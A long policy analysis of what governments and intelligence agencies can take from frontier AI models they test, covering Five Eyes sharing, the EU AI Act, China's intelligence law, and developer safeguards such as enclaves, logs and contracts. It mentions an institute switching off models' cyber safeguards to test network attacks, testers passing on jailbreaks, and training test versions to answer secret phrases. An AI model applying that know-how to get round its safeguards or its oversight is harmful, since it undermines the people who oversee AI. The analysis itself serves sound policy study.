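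The agencies have shared hacking tools before. Canadian documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe WARRIORPRIDE, a spyware platform shared across the Five Eyes. In 2015 The Intercept reported, based on other leaked documents, that GCHQ and the NSA had broken into Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards, and stolen keys that protect phone calls. Gemalto said the two agencies had probably attacked it, but denied that they could have stolen keys on a massive scale. The case suggests that allied agencies will take secrets from a private company in a friendly country, at least when the secrets help them intercept messages.

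There is no public evidence that the Five Eyes countries have shared test results or access to frontier models through the alliance. Their publications on AI are mostly security advice, such as their joint guidance of April 2024 on deploying AI systems safely.

Membership didn't protect the allies' access in 2026. The Australian Academy of Science complained in its *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry that Australian researchers and companies lost the most advanced models in June because of the American export controls. In July a committee of British MPs warned that Britain's partners could cut off its access to important technology "at whim" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). This is only weak evidence about secret sharing, because the NSA could show GCHQ a model on a classified network while the White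 House kept it from AISI.

### Use, disclosure and theft

Intelligence sharing raises fears that an ally might itself use the model or tell others about its weaknesses, and that attackers might break into the ally's systems and steal what the ally has.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) December results show how useful a model could be to an ally that is testing it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and gave them a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target systems in every completed run, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, a tester with 30 days of access could carry out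 about 46 attacks one after another for less than $8,000. Real attacks would be harder, because no human defenders were watching the test network and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

GCHQ's defensive arm, the NCSC, had helped review the network's security design, and it published advice to British organisations based on the results. This shows why a government wants early tests, and the institute and its security partners did this part in public. An intelligence analyst with the same access could have used the model against a real foreign network. OpenAI would have had to rely on its logs to notice, and these might not show whether a network was real or simulated.

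An ally can pass on a model's weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, even after it loses access to the model, and the developer can't recall them. On 30 November Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI can lend expertise without revealing any company's secrets. But a developer that agreed to testing by Britain may not have agreed to share the results with other governments, so it would want its contract to require its consent before AISI passes anything on.

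Theft is a worry even if the ally keeps every promise. AI-assisted attacks recently struck the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. He added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). These reports don't show that anyone has broken into AISI. An intruder there might find transcripts, jailbreaks and login details for a hosted model, but could steal the weights only if AISI had a copy.

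The risk of theft also grows with the number of testers. If each government that tests a model has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach among five testers is nearly 10 percent. American agencies add to this risk too, since foreign hackers have broken into them more than once.

The White House's stated aim of securing American systems first makes most sense as protection against leaks and theft, since Washington probably doesn't expect GCHQ to attack American networks. Delaying allies' access helps with this, because someone who steals access to a model after American defenders have used it to repair their software will find fewer flaws. But the delay leaves British systems without the same head start, and it doesn't stop an ally from using the model against other countries once that ally gets access.

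### The European Union's AI Office

Unlike AISI, the European Union has the legal power to demand access to models for testing. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model. It may do so if a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the act, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through the developer's usual interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, but that phrase might be broad enough to cover them.

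The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the act covers only providers that put models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The AI Office therefore couldn't have used Article 92 to demand access to Mythos 5.1, while AISI at least had a chance of getting it through goodwill. A developer unhappy with an EU demand could also keep its next model out of Europe, though it would lose a large market.

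Developers get clearer protection from the EU than from the American order on covered frontier models. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The American order doesn't mention deletion. The EU may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If the Commission breaks these rules, a developer can challenge it in the EU's courts and claim damages. In 1985 the EU's highest court held the Commission liable for letting a company discover who had informed on it.

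The AI Office also has less reason to misuse a model, because the Commission has no signals-intelligence agency. A developer's main worry is probably theft, especially after the recent attack on the Commission.

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, and it doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office therefore can't use Article 92 to obtain a model for European intelligence services. But the act doesn't stop a member state's intelligence service from using a model it got some other way, such as through a national test. Whether the service may do so depends on that country's law.

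### France's evaluation institute

France created an institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for businesses. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. It isn't a separate legal body and has no power of its own to make a developer submit a model.

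A security secretariat has a more formal role in the French institute than GCHQ has in AISI, but France separates defence from espionage more strictly than Britain does. ANSSI, which protects French computer systems, is part of the secretariat, while a different agency, the DGSE, spies abroad. Britain's counterpart to ANSSI, the NCSC, is part of GCHQ. An AI model that ANSSI examined would therefore not be inside an intelligence agency, although ANSSI and the DGSE exchange information about cyberattacks and could exchange test results too.

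France also has a leading AI developer, Mistral, which gives it a commercial interest that Britain mostly lacks. The directorate that helps steer INESIA is responsible for helping French companies grow. An American developer considering a test in Paris might therefore worry at least as much about a competitor learning its methods as about French intelligence using its model.

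## Chinese intelligence law and Chinese developers

Most of the strongest models from outside the United States come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. American officials often argue that these companies must help Chinese intelligence whenever it asks, and usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. The law does create a duty to help, but lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes and how much the text matters in a country where the Communist Party stands above the courts.

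### What the National Intelligence Law provides

The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as China's first official authorisation of intelligence work, and notes that the law does not name the agencies involved. Article 5 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) covers the state security organs and the intelligence arms of the police and the military. As amended in 2018, the law has 32 articles, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018).

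Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). They must also keep secret any intelligence work they know about. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand the help they need. Neither article lists the kinds of help or mentions a court.

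Two other articles give officers more specific powers. Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question people, and examine or collect files, materials and objects. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications tools, sites and buildings, and install equipment there. Afterwards they must return what they requisitioned, pay for its use and compensate the owner for any damage.

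Suppose the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wants an unreleased DeepSeek model. Article 17 could give it temporary use of a data centre, but model weights are not a building or a communications tool, and returning them would mean little once they had been copied. Article 16 fits better because weights are files, though the drafters were presumably thinking of records. The ministry would probably find it easiest to ask DeepSeek for a copy as necessary assistance under Article 14.

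Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can be warned or detained for up to 15 days, and prosecuted if the obstruction is a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work, so a company that published a demand could be in more trouble than one that quietly refused it.

The law also contains protections. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of people and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. Like the American Trade Secrets Act, Article 19 restricts disclosure but leaves the agency free to use what it learns. Article 25 provides compensation for property that people lose by helping the agencies. Under Article 27, anyone may complain about abuses, and the receiving authority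 must investigate and tell the complainant the result, but the law sets out no procedure for suing.

### Open-ended or defensive

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security law, argues that the duty is open-ended. The law doesn't define "intelligence", and Article 2 ties intelligence work to President Xi Jinping's concept of national security, which covers the economy, technology and culture as well as defence. The law doesn't define obstruction either, so an official might treat failure to help as obstruction. Tanner thought the drafters were shifting people's obligations from defence to offence. China's earlier counterespionage law mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, while the 2017 law requires them to help Chinese ones.

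The difference remains in the current version of the older law. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, requires internet companies to give state security organs "necessary support and assistance" only when those organs are investigating espionage.

Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum made a more detailed case in a 2024 essay for the website China Law Translate. He pointed to Article 11, under which the agencies should collect information about conduct that endangers China's security or interests and that foreigners carry out, direct or support, in order to prevent, stop or punish it. Article 7 has no penalty of its own, since punishment requires obstruction. The words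 "according to law" also mean that other statutes apply, such as the one that protects personal information.

Daum's reading fits the text better than the claim that every Chinese company must spy on request. But a defensive purpose can still be broad. From Beijing's point of view, a foreign army's plan to defend Taiwan endangers China's interests, so an agency could describe most military espionage as defence. Carlsson (2025) adds in *Kinas underrättelselag* that rules issued under the counterespionage law treat even publishing distorted facts as related to espionage if this could harm state security. An agency could therefore demand that an AI developer translate intercepted messages or search a foreign network for flaws, and call the work defensive.

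The drafting history is ambiguous too. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner saw this as a softening but doubted it would give businesses much relief. Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the general word "organisations" to cover every type of organisation. Her explanation seems more likely, because a company is plainly an organisation.

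Daum and Carlsson both doubt that the law's wording matters much in practice. Daum titled his essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, and accepted that companies would find it hard to resist a direct request. Carlsson writes that the law confirmed an existing practice, and that refusal is difficult more because of power relations and custom than because of any statute. If they are right, repealing the law would change little for DeepSeek.

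### Huawei's legal opinion

In May 2018 Huawei tried to settle the question in its favour by giving the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) lists the opinion's four main claims: no law lets officials demand a back door, Chinese law protects companies' legitimate interests, the intelligence law doesn't apply to subsidiaries and staff abroad, and officials may demand help only for specific purposes such as counterterrorism.

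The first claim is literally correct, since no Chinese statute mentions back doors. But Lester Ross, an American lawyer in Beijing, called it "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of what cooperation Huawei owed. Wang Congwei, a Chinese lawyer, said the company could not refuse an official request. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, thought the argument about territory was irrelevant, since a company that disobeyed the state would face consequences regardless of the law.

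Huawei also had the London law firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. The firm found the analysis sound but wasn't authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes Clifford Chance's warning that the review was not a legal opinion on how that law applies, and notes that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also its deputy Party secretary. These details weaken Huawei's claim that the advice was independent, but they don't show that Zhong Lun misread the statute.

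Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, argued that Huawei's lawyers had wrongly assumed that Chinese courts restrain the government. The courts "are an arm of the state", he told Reynolds in *US Legal Expert*. He also thought that a parent company in China would have to pass an official order on to its foreign subsidiaries, whatever law governed those subsidiaries. Huawei's experts replied in November 2019 that the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law if officials forced it to install spyware. They pointed to a public database with millions of cases in which firms had challenged official acts.

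Chinese companies and citizens sue officials over matters such as land and licences, and sometimes win. But the law that lets them sue excludes acts of state in areas such as national defence and foreign affairs, and officials could argue that an intelligence demand is an act of state. A Chinese lawyer who asked not to be named told Yang that there was no such case and no such path to court. Zhong Lun answered that rare disputes naturally leave no published precedents, which is fair, but a company deciding whether to refuse a demand would want at least one.

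In June 2020 the FCC sided with Huawei's critics and confirmed that carriers could not spend certain federal subsidies on the company's equipment. It found that the law compels Huawei "to assist the Chinese government in espionage activities", according to Daily Journal's *FCC Designates Huawei As National Security Threat* (2020). FCC (2020) also lists ways the government can put pressure on Huawei without using the law, such as controlling subsidies, exerting influence through the company's union, and making threats. To support its legal finding, the FCC cited a Swedish law firm's analysis, which had cautioned that it was a literal reading of an English translation.

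Nobody has tested that finding in an American court. An appeals court upheld the general rule on subsidies but dismissed Huawei's complaints about its initial designation as premature, according to Justia's *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). Other American officials read the law as the FCC did. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which warns American companies about foreign spies, tells them that the law creates "affirmative" duties to give Chinese intelligence access, and that these duties extend to foreign companies.

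On the evidence, Zhong Lun's opinion is a defensible reading of the statute, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen if state security officers asked Huawei for help. Chinese ministers have repeatedly promised that they don't ask companies to spy abroad. No public record shows Huawei receiving such a demand, but the duty of secrecy would probably have kept one hidden.

### The 48-hour rule for software flaws

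There is better evidence about a narrower duty, to report product flaws to the government. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes rules on flaws in software and network equipment that three Chinese government bodies, including the industry ministry, published in July 2021. The rules took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours, which is normally too soon to have repaired it. If the repair takes 60 days, officials know about the flaw for about 58 days before users can protect themselves.

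According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary and Del Rosso concluded that the reports reach state-sponsored hackers. Their argument depends on whom the industry ministry shares the reports with, because the ministry doesn't run those hackers. They traced a route through the national computer emergency team to partners including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security.

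The Ministry of State Security carries out most of China's cyberespionage abroad, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). Its 13th Bureau, the testing centre that reviewed Windows source code for the Chinese government, also collects software flaws. Adam Kozy told the commission that this gave the ministry "better exploits and tooling", and listed it among the ministry's advantages over the military's hackers (*Adam Kozy Testimony*, 2022).

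The flaws come from a small community. War on the Rocks found that China's leading flaw-finders work at the companies that pass the most vulnerabilities to the Ministry of State Security. Lawfare reports that employees of i-SOON, a hacking contractor, believed provincial branches of China's security agencies gave contractors attack methods from the Tianfu Cup, the country's main hacking contest. The employees were well placed to hear about this, but their belief doesn't prove it happened.

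Recorded Future, an American security company, looked for signs of this in the 13th Bureau's public database of flaws. In 2017 it found that the database listed flaws an average of 13 days after their first disclosure, compared with 33 days for the American equivalent. Some dangerous flaws took far longer to appear, including ones that Chinese hackers were exploiting in the meantime. A few months later Recorded Future reported that someone had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 of the late entries, which hid the delays.

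The flaws were already public elsewhere, so the delay mostly kept Chinese users uninformed, though the changed dates suggest that the database's operators had something to hide. The study also predates the 48-hour rule. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and that this "likely" reflected the rule's first full year. Microsoft did not trace any attack to a particular report, and better detection could explain part of the rise. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) examined whether the rule affected disclosures to companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat, and the charts in its appendix show no effect.

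The Chinese government has punished one company for reporting a software flaw to the maker first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet uses, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the program. The industry ministry then suspended the division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The penalty was mild, but other companies will have noticed it.

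The rule was written before models could find flaws in large numbers. It requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the government, but only encourages them to report flaws in other companies' products. It also forbids them to disclose unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. If Zhipu used one of its models to find a hundred flaws in Windows, it could report them to Microsoft but not to an American clearinghouse. After the Log4j case, it would probably report them to the Chinese government too. The state could then get the flaws, which are a good hacking model's most valuable output, without obtaining the model.

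### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

China's military uses DeepSeek's models. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle running on one, and Reuters later found about a dozen military procurement notices from that year mentioning DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records. The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing users' information with China's surveillance authorities, but offered no public proof.

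None of this shows that the government compelled DeepSeek to do anything. An arms maker can download the company's published models, and a company that helps willingly hasn't had its models taken. The evidence about Moonshot doesn't show compulsion either. The user with army links whose question about surveillance footage reached Claude in 2026 had apparently used Moonshot's Kimi service much as any customer would.

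The government's most routine access comes through regulation. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If regulators ask, the companies must also explain their training data and provide technical help. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models with politically sensitive questions. China therefore requires testing before release, although the known purpose is mostly censorship. Because regulators can block a release, they have strong leverage over developers even without an intelligence law.

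State shareholdings give the Chinese government some additional influence over developers. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Zhipu raised money in 2025 from investors linked to several city governments. DeepSeek's early money came instead from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer. Yet the military seems at least as interested in DeepSeek as in companies with state shareholders, so shareholdings are a poor guide to which companies help the military.

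Control over staff may matter more. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets or be detained. The Information reported the same month that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports. Chinese law also lets the government cite national security to stop citizens from leaving, so it can keep engineers from joining a competitor abroad.

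### Published weights

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and its licence for R1, released in January 2025, allows anyone to use, alter and sell the model. An intelligence agency can copy those weights onto its own machines and train the model further on secret documents. It doesn't need to seize the model or ask DeepSeek, which won't know that this has happened.

Foreign agencies can also use a model whose weights are public, so a country's intelligence law has little effect on who can use it. The NSA can run DeepSeek's models, and Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's Llama to build a tool for analysing intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that in China.

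A state could still want what a developer keeps private. A company usually has a better model in training than the one it has published, and a state that wanted a few months' lead would have to ask the company for it. Some Chinese models are never published. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, private. Developers also don't publish their training data, their failed experiments, or most of what their engineers know about building the next model.

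Users' conversations are the most exposed. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores them on servers in China, where officials have several legal ways to get them. Tanner notes that the Cybersecurity Law gives officials more specific powers over company networks and data than the intelligence law does. Wang and other lawyers thought Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China, and DeepSeek would be in the same position. A foreign company can keep its conversations from DeepSeek by running the published weights on its own computers.

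### American and British powers compared

The Chinese duty is the broadest as written because it covers every organisation and any help the agencies consider necessary. The American Defense Production Act is a doubtful basis for demanding a model's weights. A British national security notice comes closer to the Chinese law, but it applies only to telecommunications operators in the United Kingdom and needs a judicial commissioner's approval.

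Courts make a larger difference. American companies have often challenged secret demands for records, as Tanner points out. In 2016 Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for emails stored in Dublin, though Congress later changed the law. Anthropic won one of its two cases over the Pentagon's designations and lost the other. American courts offer companies much less recourse against export controls, and Britain's tribunal works largely in secret. But in both countries a company can put its case to judges who sometimes rule against the government. In China, no company is publicly known to have challenged an intelligence demand in court.

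Companies in Britain, like those in China, seem less able to refuse their government publicly than companies in the United States. British notices are secret, so Apple could not explain why it withdrew its strongest encryption from new users there in 2025. Anthropic refused the Pentagon openly and kept its model.

A Chinese developer would have a harder time doing either. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request from Beijing, except by leaving the country, and DeepSeek could hardly leave while its staff and servers are in China. Founders also remember Jack Ma, who criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks the authorities had halted the $37 billion share sale of Ant, the payments company he founded. Some companies may still bargain quietly, because an agency that wants a good model needs willing engineers, but outsiders are unlikely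 to hear about it.

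## How developers limit what testers can take

Outside China, a developer can usually set conditions before it agrees to a test. Some are technical and work even if the agency breaks its promises, while others depend on a contract or on politics. Most of these conditions make the test worse in some way. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study by the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to their risks and recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical testing.

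### Hosting, logs and limits

Hosting the model on the developer's own servers makes the weights harder to copy and lets the developer cut off access, but testers can still distill the model or use it for other work during the test. A controlled interface can provide most of the deeper access described by Charnock and colleagues, so the main drawback is that testers can't easily ask classified questions.

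Logs of the testers' questions help a developer notice misuse and distillation, but they don't prevent either. The developer can also see the test questions in the logs and could train its next model to do well on them, even by accident.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends a stricter rule for AI companies' own staff that would suit testers too. Nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs temporary access must give a colleague a reason. In a test, this would tie every session to a named person and a purpose. It would cause some delay, but other teams in the agency would find it harder to borrow a login. A tester could still pass on the model's answers.

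Rate limits reduce how much text an agency can collect. Suppose a hacking test has 2,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt. The test needs 1 billion tokens, and a cap of that size would limit the agency to about 8 percent of the 13 billion it could otherwise collect in a month. But ten attempts are too few to find rare abilities. A tester would need about 300 attempts per task to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an answer that the model gives one time in a hundred. A cap also doesn't stop an agency from using its whole allowance on the most valuable questions.

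Expiry dates work in much the same way. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials wanted to cut access from the 90 days in the rejected draft of Executive Order 14409 to 14. A model generating 5,000 tokens a second would produce about 39 billion tokens in 90 days and about 6 billion in 14. The shorter period would also leave testers less time to develop new tests. A developer can easily enforce an expiry date on its own servers, but on the agency's machines it works only if the agency doesn't alter the software or the clock.

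A developer can also build a separate version of the model for the test. If the testers want to measure hacking ability, this version could answer hacking questions freely but refuse other dangerous requests, which would make it less useful for other work. The developer could also train it to give odd replies to secret phrases, which would help the developer recognise a leaked copy. This method wouldn't expose an agency that kept its copy on a closed network. Test results also apply less to the model on sale the more the test version differs from it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible.

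Secure rooms limit what testers can carry away, but testers can still memorise something short, such as a jailbreak. If the room belongs to the developer, the testers probably can't bring classified questions into it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework would have models stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accesses them. This protects the developer less if the agency runs those environments, because the agency would then hold both the copy of the model and the logs.

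Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the government's review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict the company. But the order calls for protection against insiders when the government has access, so "employees" could also mean government employees, in which case the limit would protect the company.

### Testing a model without seeing it

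Confidential computing lets a developer and a tester keep secrets from each other. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the people running the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which lets outsiders check that nobody has swapped the program.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first test of this kind on a company's closed model. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit, tested it with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined. The method has seven steps:

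1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. That side can switch it off, but gets no other special power.
2. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with the software it expects. Neither sends anything secret until they match.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to practise with.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The tester sends the questions and the code for the test.
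5. Each side reads the other's code, with any trade secrets blacked out. A checking program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.
7. They shut down the enclave, and the chip destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

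AVERI tested a Google model without seeing its weights, and Google did not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body, then tested the same commercial model with its own secret questions. Anthropic and the British institute had tried an earlier version of the method in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and a few public biology questions. That test ran in under two hours once everything was in the secure enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

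An enclave makes the weights harder to copy, and it can also restrict an agency to running code the developer has approved. If that code only asks 10,000 fixed questions and releases a single score, the agency can't use the model to search a foreign network or collect training material. The protection is weaker if the code releases the answers. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them. An intelligence agency with the same arrangement could keep the answers, and the developer would have no logs of the questions. A developer worried about distillation would therefore want the answers scored inside the enclave.

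The encryption slows computing by less than 5 percent. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Since both sides must approve the code, the method suits a fixed list of questions better than red-teaming, in which the next question depends on the last answer. The method also has to scale to larger models. The test used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would need at least 13 such chips.

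The test's other weaknesses mostly put the tester's secrets at risk. The two sides could not fully check Google's proprietary code, but AVERI agreed to go ahead. Google also owned the cloud and ran the services that verified the enclave. An agency with secret questions about warheads would probably refuse these terms and want the enclave in its own building. Moving it there would put the developer at risk, because someone with physical access can attack the chip. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000.

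On 27 March 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had signed a cooperative research agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined to study ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for secrecy and does not report a test of any model. NIST also has a programme that tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Hiding the data protects the tester's questions but does not by itself protect the developer's model.

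Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights just so it could keep its test questions secret. This suggests developers rarely agree to share weights for that reason, though the researchers might not know about a classified arrangement.

### Contract terms

A contract can forbid an agency from doing things that technical measures can't prevent, such as training a model on answers the agency already has. The six clauses below mostly cover use and copying.

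| Clause | What it hinders | What it leaves open | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only for a stated purpose | Use beyond the agreed test | Misuse that the developer can't see | Testers may need permission to follow up a surprise |
| Deletion by a set date | Later use and distillation | What staff remember, and copies nobody admits to | Nobody can recheck the original answers |
| No training on the answers | Distillation | Any other use of the answers | Testers can't use them to train an automatic grader |
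| Access only for named staff | Use by other teams | Misuse by the named staff | Fewer specialists can help |
| Notice before sharing | Spread of jailbreaks and results | Sharing that the law permits regardless | Warnings may arrive late |
| The developer owns the findings | Claims by the agency to control them | Secret use of the same findings | Testers may need permission to publish |

None of these clauses prevents a state from compelling access, controlling a release or seizing a company, though explicit promises can strengthen a developer's claim for compensation.

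Deletion is particularly difficult because it also destroys the evidence of what the testers did. Suppose the agency deletes its transcripts after 90 days, and a year later the developer suspects that analysts used the model against a foreign network. If the developer hosted the model, it can check its own logs, but otherwise nobody can check what happened. An outside auditor could keep a sealed set of transcripts that neither the agency nor the developer could open alone, but that copy could also be stolen.

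It is hard to know how many of these clauses developers get. A spokesperson described CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as reflecting "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such memoranda often record intentions that neither side can enforce. The newer agreements are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The release does not mention deletion, training on outputs or ownership of findings. Flexibility helps testers, but vague wording would make it harder for a developer to show that testers had broken the agreement.

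Britain published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These are short, non-binding statements of shared aims, so they reveal little about the terms of a test.

The White House shares the details of its framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, which gave them a chance to ask for better terms, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. A White House official said that the government doesn't necessarily publish unclassified material. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies were sued in September amid criticism of how little they had revealed.

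### Choosing the tester or refusing the test

A developer can reduce the risk of misuse by choosing a tester that has little use for the model, such as CAISI, which, unlike the NSA, doesn't break into foreign networks. OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger CAISI in June, and it discussed preserving the centre's power with administration officials, according to the Hindustan Times. A civilian tester can still share its results, however, and it lacks some of the classified knowledge and computing power that a good test needs. CAISI would also offer less protection if the White House took closer control of it, and the plan reported by Reuters to move three of its officials suggests this could happen.

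Independent evaluators could work inside the developer's offices and give the government their findings but not the model. This would make the model harder to copy or to use beyond the test. But few such evaluators could judge a model's answer about warheads, and the government might not trust people the developer pays.

The external auditors promised in September's accord with the White House are a weaker protection. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord doesn't name them or set detailed standards for what they must test. They are supposed to check whether a developer's controls on its own models work, so their audits won't show the developer what an agency did with a model.

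Usage policies limit what government customers may do. In 2024 Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on weapons design and malicious hacking. Testers often need exceptions because they have to ask a model for things the policies forbid. An exception that is too broad can also permit those requests outside testing.

A developer must also be able to enforce its policy. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's data. It could check those records and switch the services off because the services ran on Microsoft's computers, and it could have done neither if the unit had run the software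 on its own premises.

Developers can limit a government's attempts to compel access or control their customers by suing or publicly refusing, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, but a court can't erase what an agency has already learned. Lawsuits and refusals may also put useful cooperation at risk, such as Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy to test models for nuclear risks.

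A developer can also withhold a model, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The tester then cannot use or distill the model before release, but it cannot test it either. Withholding protects much less once the model is on sale, because an agency can subscribe like any other customer.

### Five developers compared

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI but have protected themselves in different ways. OpenAI has mostly tried to influence who does the testing. Sam Altman called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also said that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improve.

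Anthropic has been the developer most willing to refuse a government customer. It has seldom objected to government testing, and in June it promised the US government more early access even after the Pentagon dispute. Its main public concern has been what the government does with Claude after testing.

Google set the best public example of a technical protection by putting one of its closed models through the double-blind test. The model was small and already on sale, so this doesn't show that Google would do the same with an unreleased frontier model.

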